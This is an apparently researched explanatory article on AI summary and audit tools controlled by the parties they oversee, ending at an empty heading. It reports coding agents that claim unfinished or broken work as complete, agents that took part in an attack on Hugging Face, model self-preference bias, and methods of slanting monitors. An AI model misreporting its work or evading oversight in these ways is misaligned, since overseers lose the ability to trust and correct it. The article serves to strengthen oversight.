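# AI analysis tools controlled by the people or systems they help to oversee

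## What it means for the overseen to control the overseer's AI

An AI analysis tool is an AI system that searches, classifies or summarizes records for an overseer, the person or body that has to check someone else's conduct. The overseer may be a company's board, a regulator, an outside investigator or the user of an AI program. The overseen party is the person, company or AI system being checked. Sometimes the overseen party also chooses the tool, writes its instructions or supplies the records it reads.

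The overseen usually control the overseer's AI through its configuration, and rarely by dictating its summaries. The configuration includes every setting that affects what the tool reports, including the data it can reach, the model it uses, its instructions, its thresholds and its filters. A threshold might keep any loss under a million dollars out of a summary, and a filter might skip documents marked as drafts. Neither setting introduces a false statement, but either can prevent an overseer from learning about a problem.

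### Language models, agents and transcripts

The model in such a tool is usually a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever text it receives. When an overseer types a question, the model also receives the records, or extracts from them, and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from whoever runs the tool. The system prompt comes before the question, and the reader of the answers usually does not see it. The answer depends on all of this text.

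An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as opening files, running programs and browsing the web. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and agents to autopilots, which plan and carry out a task with little human involvement. The software around an agent keeps a transcript of its actions and sometimes its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts or answers. This reasoning can help an investigator, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) note in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that earlier research found a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer.

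The study distinguishes the plan an agent announces, the log of what it did, and the report it writes at the end. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the surrounding software records the log as each action happens, so an overseer can use the log to check what the agent wrote.

### From the record to the decision

Suppose an engineer at a chemical company emails her manager that a relief valve has failed its pressure test twice and that the plant is running anyway. The email is a source record, one of the original documents, logs or messages that a tool reads. Six weeks later, a board committee will vote on expanding the plant, and its members will prepare by reading an AI summary.

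The e-mail first has to be in the collection. If the company's staff load the formal safety reports but leave out the mailboxes, the model never receives the warning. A tool's coverage is the share of the relevant source records that it received, and a reader cannot work this out from the summary alone. Even if the e-mail is in the collection, the model may not receive it, because many tools search the collection first and pass only the closest matches to the model. A search for "safety incidents" can miss a message about a valve.

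If the e-mail does reach the model, the result depends on which model it is and what instructions it has. One model may treat the two failed tests as the main fact in the file, while another may treat them as a maintenance detail, so whoever picked the model chose between those results, knowingly or not. A system prompt that ranks every item by the company's own risk ratings will put the valve at the bottom if the plant manager rated it minor. The committee might then read the true statement that "maintenance items at the plant remain under review" and approve the expansion without asking about the valve, because nothing on the page gives them a reason to.

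In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a loss of this kind, though in software work rather than a boardroom. They asked readers questions about the state of 37 programming tasks. Readers with the full record of an agent's work recovered 92.7% of the answers, while readers with only the agent's reports recovered 52.0%. The agents themselves answered 93.6% of the questions when asked. They could therefore have supplied most of the missing facts, but a supervisor who has not heard of a failure does not know to ask about it.

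### Three settings

Executives' own staff may set up the AI tool that summarizes papers for the directors who supervise those executives. The law firm Goodwin's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026) recommends, with good reason, that directors keep to company-controlled platforms, because using consumer chatbots can expose confidential material and forfeit legal privilege. *Using AI in the Boardroom*, by DeNicola, Berlin and Smilowitz of the accounting firm PwC, gives similar advice and adds that company lawyers should consider whether management ought to review directors' prompts. A director who followed all of this advice could end up checking the executives with a tool that their staff run, while the executives read her questions. Goodwin would still restrict access to material from the directors' private sessions.

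An AI company can supply both the evidence about its systems and the model used to analyze it. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI selected the transcripts for the investigation by keyword search. It also supplied the model that did most of the reading, along with free credits to run it. Some of the attacking agents were copies of that model.

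When an AI agent summarizes its own work, it is both the system being overseen and the analysis tool. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported a problem as fixed. The agent had changed the code, but its new routine discarded every piece of database code it was supposed to process, because each piece began with a comment. The fault emerged only when the user checked and challenged the claim.

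That user had some reason to look. Many users do not, and the agents' reports give them little help in deciding whether to. Across 5,851 real sessions between developers and coding agents, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that an agent's closing report covered about one action in eleven. Some omission is reasonable, since a summary that listed every file the agent opened would be useless. It is more troubling that the share was no different in sessions that later needed human correction, because this means an overseer could not treat a thin report as a warning sign. Older research on trust in automation assumed that a designer chose what the operator would see, but here the agent whose behavior is in question writes the report.

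### What is old and what is new

Overseers have always depended on information from the people they oversee. DeNicola and colleagues observe that boards still receive nearly all their information from management. Economists have long studied the general problem, that someone who delegates work knows less about it than the person doing it, as the principal-agent problem. A Hoover Institution paper attributes repeated board failures, in areas including financial reporting and the choice of chief executives, to the flow of information between management and the board.

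The Hoover paper, PwC and Goodwin all expect AI to narrow this gap, since a director with a good tool can search the record and test management's assumptions herself. Enriques and Zetzsche, two legal scholars, argued in the *Hastings Law Journal* in 2020 that technology will not weaken management's hold on what the board knows as long as management controls the code, data sources and algorithms behind the board's reports. The two positions are compatible, since AI gives directors a view of their own if the board controls the tool, and otherwise makes them depend on management in one more way.

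That layer differs from a briefing by a person first in its reach. An aide who slants briefings has to do it each time, and may refuse or tell others, whereas one line in a system prompt applies to every question from every reader. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, discovered a line telling the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation," as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. Grok was a general chatbot, not an oversight tool, but the case is similar because the line changed what the public could learn from Grok about its owner.

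The users could find the line only because xAI publishes Grok's system prompts. The Independent contrasted this with more closed AI companies, which keep their prompts hidden. A director or regulator may also be unable to see the settings behind a summary. Still, a written instruction has an advantage over a human briefer's private motives, because someone with access can read, date and remove it. xAI removed this one as soon as users complained.

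The output also looks impartial. Experienced directors know to second-guess material that a chief executive has selected. Enriques and Zetzsche predict, but do not show experimentally, that directors will find this harder when the selection seems to come from an objective machine. They warn that executives could control directors without the directors suspecting it. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites a consistent finding from social media, where readers of AI summaries wrongly perceived polarized discussions as balanced. An AI tool is also harder to question than a person. Directors can cross-examine an officer or an outside expert, whose duties and professional standing are at stake, but Goodwin notes that an AI tool offers no such assurance.

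### Deliberate slant, unintended slant and ordinary error

A tool can make mistakes without being biased. Suppose a file contains 100 facts that count against the overseen party and 100 in its favor. A tool that omits 20 of each is inaccurate but not biased. A tool that omits 35 of the damaging facts and 5 of the favorable ones is biased, even though it also omits 40 facts and would get the same score on a simple test of completeness. A second reading may recover some of what the unbiased tool missed, but a second reading by the biased tool will tend to favor the overseen party again. Even unbiased omissions are not quite neutral for an overseer, because a board can usually manage without hearing of a success but cannot act on a fault it never hears about.

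Slant is deliberate when someone arranges the records or the configuration to change what the overseer learns. The best-documented case involves an ordinary search engine. Reuters, in an article republished by Carrier Management (2025), described internal Meta documents about the company's Ad Library, a public database of Facebook and Instagram ads. Meta's staff had noticed that Japanese regulators searched the library to judge how well the company was fighting scams. The staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people used to find scam ads, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists." Meta later also changed a default so that searches returned only active ads and past frauds no longer appeared.

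Meta disputes that any of this was misleading. Its spokesman pointed out that the company deleted the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scams in the search results meant fewer scams on the platforms. That is true of the ads it deleted. But staff had removed scams most thoroughly where they expected regulators to look, so the search results regulators saw would make the rest of the platform seem cleaner than it is.

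An instruction to the AI can have a similar effect without changing any record. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) compares a neutral summary of a court decision with one that a language model has tailored to a particular party, and looks for key legal points missing from the tailored version. A reader could check every sentence of such a summary against the judgment and find no errors, despite the omissions.

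AI tools can also slant their output without being asked to. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI news summaries were generally less partisan than the articles, but they toned down 41.2% of articles favorable to Republicans and only 22.6% of unfavorable ones. Readers of the summaries would therefore see criticism of Republicans at full strength more often than praise. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a different kind of slant in coding agents. The further the agents' work departed from their announced plan, the more their final reports resembled that plan.

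Commercial incentives can bias a tool in a way that is neither fully deliberate nor fully accidental. Enriques and Zetzsche argue that software suppliers know who in a company chooses and directs them, and will design their products to suit those people. If those people are managers, a tool meant for the board can favor management even though no manager asked for it.

Outsiders often cannot determine intent. A cofounder of xAI blamed the Grok instruction on an employee who thought it would help and had not asked anyone. If so, the employee acted deliberately but without the company's authorization. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) avoids the question of intent by counting an agent as overclaiming when its final response reports work that its transcript shows it did not do. In the paper's file-review tasks, agents left at least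 one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. Although nobody had told them to conceal anything, they claimed a full review or did not mention the gap in 80.4% of those incomplete runs.

An overseer may have to allow for error, unintended slant and deceit in the same tool. METR's investigators expected that the model OpenAI supplied had made mistakes they had not caught, suspected that it had described the agents under study too charitably, and could not rule out that it had lied. Whether a slant is deliberate still matters, because people who slant a tool on purpose can adapt to the checks they know about, as Meta's staff did with the regulators' searches. An unintended slant is easier to measure because it does not adapt, but an overseen party that benefits from it has little reason to look for it.

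## Listing who controls each part of the tool

An overseer who cannot tell whether a slant is deliberate can still find out who could have caused it. She needs a list of the tool's parts that names who set each one, who can change it now and who would notice a change. The parts are the records the tool can reach, the search that picks passages from them, the model, the system prompt, the categories and thresholds, the redaction of answers, the limits on questions and time, and the later updates and logs. Being named on the list doesn't imply wrongdoing, because nearly every setting has a legitimate reason to exist.

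### Records and search

Staff who connect a tool to a company's files leave some out because old systems are expensive to connect, personnel files are private, and lawyers hold back privileged letters. Exclusions like these can also remove the mailboxes in which engineers complained. Readers can't tell from the summary whether files were left out for a legitimate reason or to hide problems, but legitimate exclusions are more likely to come with a written reason, a date and a count of the missing documents.

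The search narrows the records again, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Suppose the search ranks approved reports above emails. This rule is sensible, since somebody has checked an approved report, but it also places every warning that management has not accepted below the approved reports.

Anyone who can see or predict the overseer's searches can prepare for them. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) describes how Meta's staff did this with Japanese regulators and how the company extended the method to other countries. Staff built keyword lists "meant to mimic what regulators may search for." They also made Meta's systems repeat enforcement checks on every ad that appeared in a new search, so a regulator's query could lead Meta to delete ads that a later query would have found. An AI tool usually logs the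 overseer's questions, so she should ask who can read the log.

### The model

Companies choose a model for reasons such as price, speed and security, but the choice needs more scrutiny when the model will analyze records about its own maker. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to put one of two names beside each. On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o favored its own name over Claude's in 90% of its answers. Through OpenAI's programming interface, where no system prompt identified the model, the figure was 51%, about what chance would produce. Adding a line telling the model it was ChatGPT raised the figure to 91%, while a line telling it that it was Claude lowered the figure to less than 1%.

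The models also favored their own companies and chief executives, and the bias appeared when they assessed job candidates and proposals for AI technology. Matching words to names is very different from summarizing a safety file, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The result is still a reason for investigators to be wary of using a developer's model to examine that developer.

A supplier can also weaken a model on certain subjects without telling the user. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that reduced the quality of its answers to some requests about building advanced AI. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that users received these answers without notice. The only disclosure was a paragraph in a 319-page safety document. Anthropic said the safeguard was meant to avoid helping those most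 willing to break its terms, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, the company apologized and made the limits visible. Such a limit could affect a much larger share of requests in an investigation into an AI developer, because the investigator would be asking about the restricted subject.

### The system prompt

Several parties may write the instructions. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, describe a stack in which the model's provider sets the basic rules, the business that builds the product adds its own, and the user may add preferences. None of them can see everything the others wrote. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) adds that most platforms tell their models to conceal their system prompts. Companies have fair reasons for this, including protecting trade secrets and keeping people from using the text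 to get around safety rules. But it means that an overseer may receive everything a company's staff wrote and still lack the vendor's part. For this reason, Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, argue that audits of AI systems should cover system prompts.

In February 2025, the line that shielded Elon Musk and Donald Trump from accusations of misinformation was in Grok's search instructions, according to The Decoder (2025). It therefore filtered sources before the model wrote anything. An answer could have cited every remaining source accurately and still left out the accusations.

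xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed the unapproved change on an employee who, he said, had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet," Nolan reported. He added that Musk "was not involved at any point" and that the system was working as it should, because xAI keeps its prompts open. If his account is right, Musk was not responsible, but xAI's controls had a weakness, since one employee could change what Grok told the public without a second approval. The company also relied on its users to catch the mistake, which a board with a private tool cannot do.

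Overseers need to reread the prompt because the developer can change it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that xAI changed Grok's instructions again in July 2025, telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. An overseer who had last read the prompt in March would have had an outdated copy.

Even a current prompt is weak evidence of what the model will do. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh reviewed 287 papers, found contradictory claims about what system prompts achieve, and warned that regulating their text can create a "false sense of control." *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values shape their answers, tested several system prompts on Anthropic's Claude Opus models. Two long prompts cut the measured bias by more than half in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but a plain instruction not to be biased did little to reduce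 it in Opus 4.7. None of the prompts made the models' chain of thought more transparent about the bias. A company could therefore show its board, in good faith, a prompt that calls for neutrality, and the board would still have to test the model's answers.

### Categories and thresholds

Suppose a chemical company records 40 incidents in a year and rates each from 1 to 5 for severity. Twelve are rated 3 or more, and three are rated 4 or more. If the tool counts incidents rated 3 or more as serious, the board reads that 12 of the 40 incidents, or 30%, were serious. If someone raises the threshold to 4, the board reads that 3 of the 40 were serious and that the company has resolved all 3. A fact-checker would find no error in either statement, because each is true under its own definition. The nine incidents that the second statement doesn't count as serious include a relief valve that failed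 its pressure test twice, and six of the nine are still unresolved.

The same nine incidents are harder to detect if staff categorize them as maintenance items. The summary will then report 3 serious incidents out of 31, and readers can no longer tell from the total that something is missing.

The higher threshold may still be the right one. Directors who had to read about all 40 incidents would have less time for the worst 3, and an engineer might regard level 3 as routine. The timing of a change is a better clue to motive than the threshold itself, because a threshold that rose just before a bad year's report needs an explanation. The simplest protection is to print the number of incidents at every level.

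U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, hid a threshold of this kind from its regulator. It used software, though not a language model, to flag possible money laundering. From 2009 to 2014 it capped the number of alerts based on how many staff it had to review them, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. Bank staff sometimes investigated samples of the transactions the cap had excluded. They regularly found that the bank should have reported more than 25% of the sample to the authorities, and once as much as 80%. The bank responded by ending the tests. When it later reviewed six months of transactions without the old limits, it produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 more reports of suspicious activity.

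Limited staff is an innocent reason for a cap, and the bank could have told its regulator about it. Instead, an employee kept the shortage out of meeting minutes. FinCEN (2018), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, also faulted the bank for not having a suitably independent party validate the system. An overseer can use the test the bank abandoned, reading a random sample of items below the threshold, and should ask why any earlier tests of that kind stopped.

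### Redaction, limits and updates

After the model writes an answer, a filter or a person may remove names, legal advice or trade secrets. It is fair to protect employees, but a filter that replaces every name with "an employee" would hide that one manager had waived the safety test in seven of the nine middling incidents. Replacing each name with a consistent code, such as "Manager A," would protect the manager's name while still showing that the same person waived all seven tests.

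Companies also normally limit use of the tool, because reading costs money. They may cap the number of passages it reads for each question, the number of questions, the computing time for each answer or the days on which directors can log in. A cap of 20 passages may be enough for a question about what happened at one plant in May, but it is far too low for asking whether any plant has ever ignored a failed test, because a "no" is reliable only if the tool has read everything.

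Suppliers change these limits after the overseer has approved the tool. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium, because long periods of thinking had made the screen appear frozen. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) lists this as one of three product changes that led to complaints about the tool's quality. On April 16, Anthropic made another of these changes, adding a line to the system prompt that asked for less wordy answers. It found that the line, combined with other prompt changes, made the tool worse at coding, and removed it on April 20.

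The underlying model stayed the same throughout, so an overseer who had recorded only its name would have seen no change. Anthropic itself struggled to find the cause, because each change reached different users at different times and its tests did not at first reproduce the problems. Nobody has suggested that these changes favored anyone, but they are a reason for an overseer to save her questions and the answers, with dates, so that she can ask them again and compare.

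The signs below justify a closer look, though every one of them can have an innocent cause.

| Part of the tool | Sign to look for | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Missing months, mailboxes or departments; totals that differ from the company's own registers | A list of sources with dates, counts and the reason for each exclusion |
| Search | A question in an insider's words turns up facts that a plain question missed | The passages behind each answer, the ranking rules, and the names of people who can read the query log |
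| Model | Another maker's model stresses different facts in the same passages | The exact version, any extra training, and any limits on subjects |
| System prompt | The same silence or the same phrase, whatever the question | The full text from each party that added to it, with past versions |
| Categories and thresholds | A definition that changed between reports; many cases just below the line | Counts at every level and a random sample from below the line |
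| Redaction | Gaps that cluster around one person or subject | A log of removals with reasons, and consistent codes for names |
| Limits | Confident "no" answers after a partial reading | The limits in force and the number of documents read for each answer |
| Updates and logs | A different answer from unchanged records | A dated list of changes, and the names of people who can edit the logs |

### Grading independence

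After listing who controls each part of the tool, an overseer has to judge how much that control matters. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a scale for grading the independence of AI agent audits. Each audit gets a grade from 0 to 3 on three things: who controls the reviewer, which components the reviewer shares with the system under review, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall independence grade is the lowest of the three.

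| Grade | Control of the reviewer | Shared components | Integrity of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model family and version, prompts, filters, software and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organization and reporting line | A different model version, but shared software, filters or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
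| 2 | A separate organization that the overseen party hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and software; at most a shared cloud | Signed records in a log that an outside witness can check for later changes |
| 3 | A reviewer with enforceable access whom a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays | No shared AI component, a separate route to the data, and a verifiable list of components | Records from a protected system that can prove which software produced them |

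Ghanem sets out seven steps for reaching the grades:

1. List the agent's tools, permissions and memory and the systems it acts on, and do the same for any AI reviewer.
2. Map who deploys, pays for, hosts and can instruct each side. This determines the grade for control.
3. Compare the models, software, filters and hosting on both sides. If either side withholds this information, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1.
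4. Trace where each record came from, whether its collection finished and what it left out. The weakest record that the opinion depends on sets the grade for evidence.
5. Test the agent against a published list of threats, using a system that differs from it by at least one grade.
6. Have a named person, with the authority to withhold the opinion, sign it. An AI system may gather evidence but may not issue the opinion.
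7. Publish the opinion with all three grades, the share of key records whose scope is known and, if anyone has measured them, the reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates.

The third step concerns what is running, which may differ from what the company bought. Ghanem cites a package of safety filters that failed to load most of its rules and gave no warning. It also matters who does the grading. One verification company has already applied the scheme to its own systems and gave itself a 2 for control, but it acknowledged that the score was based on self-review.

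### A boardroom tool, graded

Ghanem applies the same grades when an AI agent reviews a company's work, so they can be used on a board's summary tool. Suppose the corporate secretary's office, which reports to the chief executive, runs the tool. The tool gets a 1 for control because a second team in the same reporting line runs it. It gets a 0 for shared components because it uses the same model, software and filters that managers use to draft the board papers. It gets a 1 for evidence because company staff export the records and an administrator can edit the logs. Its independence grade is 0.

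The board then hires an outside firm, which the company pays. Control rises to 2, but the independence grade stays at 0 as long as the firm uses the company's model. If the firm switches to another vendor's model and its own software, the grade rises to 1, and the editable logs become the weakest point. To reach 2, the company would also have to sign its records and let an outsider verify that nobody had changed them. Ghanem provisionally suggests 2 on all three as the minimum for high-risk uses.

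The improved tool could still report 3 serious incidents out of 40. The grades measure independence and do not cover the choice of threshold, the wording of the question or the share of relevant records in the collection. The final report is supposed to state the scope of its key records separately, but a board still needs the full list of settings to know what to ask about them.

### Where the 5.9% comes from

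Ghanem also calculates how much a conventional internal audit might find. In the example, an AI agent compares a company's orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flags any mismatches. The internal audit team has a second agent repeat the work, using the same model family, the same connecting software and the provider's logs. The audit's grades are 1 for control, 0 for shared components and 1 for evidence.

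The calculation covers four kinds of fault that the first agent has missed. Two are a duplicate invoice with altered payment details and a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that suppresses a warning. The audit has a 5.9% chance of finding and reporting each of these. The other two are an operator rewriting the log afterward and secret coordination between the two agents. The calculation assumes that ordinary logs contain no usable trace of these, so the audit finds neither. The average chance across all four is 3.0%.

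The 5.9% is the product of two numbers, both based on Ghanem's stated assumptions rather than measurements. The second agent has a 9.9% chance of catching what the first one missed, assuming that 90% of its misses have the same cause as the first agent's. The audit team then has a 60% chance of reporting what the agent caught. When Ghanem varied the share of misses with a common cause from 80% to 95% and the chance of reporting from 40% to 80%, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out any faults the human auditors find themselves. Ghanem warns readers not to quote the paper's figures as detection rates for real systems, so a board should not claim that internal audits miss 94% of faults.

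The comparisons between arrangements are more useful, though they are still hypotheses to test. In the same calculation, an outside firm that used the company's model family on tamper-evident records had an 8.9% chance of catching the kind of fault it was worst at detecting. An internal team with different components and the strongest evidence had a 51.6% chance. If that pattern holds in practice, replacing the auditor helps a company less than replacing the model used for the audit.

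### Whether the weakest grade should decide

The argument for using the lowest grade is that someone who wants a favorable report can get one by exploiting a single weakness. A reviewer under the company's control can suppress a finding, a reviewer with the same model can miss it, and altered records can support any conclusion. If a regulator appoints the auditor but the auditor runs the company's model on the agent's own account of its work, Ghanem would grade the audit 0. An average would give it a 1 and hide the problem. Averaging overstated the calculated protection against the worst kind of fault in 92.2% of the 64 possible combinations of grades, while the lowest grade overstated it in 26.6%.

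However, the rule treats a 1 for control and a 1 for evidence as equally harmful, and they may not be. The internal team with the 51.6% chance has an independence grade of only 1, because of who controls it. An audit with a 2 on every count has a higher grade but only a 45.8% chance against the faults it handles worst. A regulator's auditor with entirely separate components also gets a 1 if it relies on the provider's logs, and it has no chance against two of the four faults. A fairly good audit can therefore get the same grade as one that has no chance against some faults. Multiplying the three grades predicted the worst case slightly better than taking the lowest, though it understated the protection more often.

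The rule also assumes that somebody will exploit the weak point. If the overseen party is honest and the main danger is ordinary error, an audit with one poor grade can still catch many problems. The outside firm that uses the company's model family has an independence grade of 0, but its average chance of catching the four faults is 29.2%, mostly because it can detect a rewritten log. An overseer who has reason to suspect concealment should use the lowest grade to decide whether to rely on the tool at all. Otherwise, that grade is more useful for choosing what to fix first. In both cases she should ask for all three grades, because she cannot identify the weakness from the lowest one alone.

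## Estimating how far a slanted summary can mislead

An independence grade shows where someone could slant a tool, but a board also needs to estimate how much harm the slant could do. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) presents a simple economic model of how far one person can sway another's decision by choosing what information she gets, even if she is perfectly rational and knows he is doing this. In its example, a prosecutor decides which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to question, then must report the results honestly to a judge. Executives whose staff configure a board's analysis tool are in a similar position, because they decide in advance what the tool will search for and how it will label the results.

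### A board that knows the tool is slanted

Suppose a company's managers propose 100 product launches, of which 30 are safe and 70 are unsafe. The board knows these proportions but not which launches are safe. It approves a launch only if the launch is at least 50% likely to be safe. The managers want all 100 approved.

Without a tool, every launch looks 30% likely to be safe, so the board rejects all 100. With a tool that disclosed everything, the board would approve the 30 safe launches. The managers get more launches approved by setting up a tool that labels all 30 safe launches "safe" and gives the same label to 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Half of the 60 launches with the label are safe, which just meets the board's standard, so the board approves all 60, including the 30 unsafe ones.

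Nobody has deceived the board about the tool. In the original example, the judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions. She still convicts 60% of all defendants, because the label carries some information and she has no better evidence.

However, a board that knows the design gains nothing from the tool. If it rejects every launch, it is right about the 70 unsafe ones. If it follows the tool, it is right about 30 approvals and 40 rejections, which is also 70, but its mistakes change from blocking 30 safe launches to approving 30 unsafe ones. A board with a 50% standard treats those mistakes as equally bad, but customers who might get hurt would probably disagree.

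A board that trusts the label without question can be worse off than it would be without the tool, because the managers no longer have to stop at 30 false labels and could label every launch "safe." The board would then approve all 100 and be right about only 30.

The same arithmetic gives a rough upper limit for other cases. If a share *p* of launches is safe and an informed board requires a probability of at least *t*, the managers can win approval for at most *p*/*t* of the launches, which in this example is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. Up to 1 − *t* of the approved launches will be unsafe. A board that required 90% certainty would approve at most a third of the launches, and at most one in ten of those would be unsafe. Raising the standard therefore limits the harm even when the board can't change the tool.

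The formula applies only when *p* is below *t*. If the board would approve the launches anyway, the managers do best with a tool that reveals nothing and writes sentences like "maintenance items at the plant remain under review." This situation may be more common, since many boards expect to approve what management brings them.

The example also shows that directors should check the launches the tool passed. The slanted tool's 40 "unsafe" labels are all correct, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that, under the sender's best design, a decision-maker who does what the sender least wants is certain to be right. Directors who double-checked only the tool's warnings would find no errors and might conclude that the tool was reliable. Directors can also compare the share of launches labeled "safe" with the share that turned out safe in the past. If those figures are 60% and 30%, many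 of the "safe" labels are probably wrong, though the comparison is only useful if the past figures come from someone other than the managers.

### Adding an independent check

One remedy is to have outside engineers look for unsafe launches that the tool passed. Min and Ederer (2025) studied this kind of check in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* and found that a weak one may achieve nothing, because the sender responds by lying more.

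Suppose the engineers catch a quarter of the unsafe launches that the tool labels "safe." If the managers didn't change the tool, about 22 unsafe launches would get through instead of 30. A launch with the label and no objection from the engineers would then be more than 50% likely to be safe, so the managers could have the tool mislabel more unsafe launches and still get the board's approval. If they retune it to label 40 unsafe launches "safe," the engineers catch 10, the other 30 get through, and the board again approves 60 launches.

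In general, if the engineers catch a share *c*, the managers can keep approvals at 60% by passing (3/7)/(1 − *c*) of the unsafe launches. This fraction reaches 100% when *c* is 4/7, or about 57%, and the managers then have no more unsafe launches to pass. The number of unsafe approvals falls only if the engineers catch a larger share than that.

| Share of false "safe" labels caught | Unsafe launches labeled "safe" | Caught by the engineers | Unsafe launches approved | Total approvals | Right decisions |
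|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| 25% | 40 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| 57% (4/7) | 70 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| 80% | 70 | 56 | 14 | 44 | 86 |
| 90% | 70 | 63 | 7 | 37 | 93 |

The last two rows assume that the engineers check only the launches the tool passed. In Min and Ederer's model, the check also exposes safe launches that the tool labeled "unsafe." Managers can exploit this by mislabeling some safe launches, which would give them about 47 approvals instead of 44 when the check catches 80%.

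The number of catches is therefore a poor measure of success. In the table, it rises from 0 to 40 while the number of unsafe approvals stays at 30. A board would learn more by counting the approved launches that later proved unsafe.

A stricter board needs a better check before it sees any benefit. With a 90% standard and no check, the managers can pass only about 3 of the 70 unsafe launches. This leaves them far more room to retune, so the check does nothing until it catches about 95% of false ratings. However, the tool can mislead such a board less even without a check. Min and Ederer show that if launches have several risk levels instead of two, flagging false ratings gives the board no benefit, however reliable the check. A flag then shows that a rating is wrong, but not what the right one is.

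How the engineers report their results makes a large difference. Min and Ederer note that their check only flags problems, whereas ordinary fact-checkers also say which claims they confirmed and which they never examined. Suppose the engineers accurately test a random half of all the launches. If they report only the failures, the managers can retune the tool as before, and 30 unsafe launches still get through. If they also list the launches that passed, the board can judge the untested ones separately. The board will approve an untested launch only if the tool's label alone makes it at least 50% likely to be safe, so the managers can get at most 3 in 7 of the unsafe ones approved. Unsafe approvals fall from 30 to 15, with no extra testing. Overseers who pay for an outside check should ask for the full list of what the checkers examined.

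### What the model leaves out

Penalties are the most important omission. Min and Ederer assume that the sender doesn't mind being caught. In the 50% row of the table, however, the engineers expose 30 false labels in every 100 launches, and most managers would expect to lose their tool or their jobs well before that. Suppose the check catches a quarter of false labels, a rate that had no effect without a penalty. Each false label then has three chances in four of winning an approval and one in four of being exposed. If being exposed hurts the managers more than three approvals would help them, they do best to tell the truth.

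However, this only works if the label is clearly false. Raising the threshold for "serious" incidents, for example, leaves the board no false statement to punish. Stronger checks can even encourage vagueness. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) models senders who must be truthful about anything verifiable, and finds that they supply less information when checking gets easier, because bold claims invite scrutiny. A board that introduces a fact-checker should therefore watch for summaries that replace figures with phrases like "broadly in line with expectations."

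People may also be more honest than the model assumes. Samad and Rentschler, in *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, had 240 students at Utah State University play a version of the game with one red ball and two blue ones. The sender saw which ball came out and earned $2 if the receiver guessed red, while the receiver earned $2 for a correct guess. Software flagged 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of false messages, depending on the group. In theory, senders should have lied more as the flagging rate rose, but over 20 paid rounds they didn't, so the checks helped. The researchers suggest that the senders disliked lying, were not sophisticated enough to compensate, or did not expect receivers to reason as carefully as the theory assumes. Managers have more time and more at stake than students, and adjusting a threshold may not feel like lying, so a board shouldn't count on the same restraint. Still,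 the 57% figure applies to an opponent who adapts perfectly, and an ordinary slanted tool may be easier to correct.

The model also assumes that nobody can alter a result once the tool has produced it. Suppose instead that the tool always reports accurately, but the managers can replace each report with probability one half. All 30 safe launches would carry the label, along with 35 unsafe ones, so a labeled launch would be only 46% likely to be safe. A board that knew this would reject every launch. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines a similar problem, in which a central bank sometimes has to release whatever message a country's leader chooses.

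Managers who want to persuade a well-informed board therefore have their own reasons to make the tool tamper-proof. Locking the settings protects directors who don't know that someone is rewriting reports. But it only proves that the tool ran as configured, which is also true of the tool that wins 60 approvals.

### Whether a skeptical reader can force disclosure

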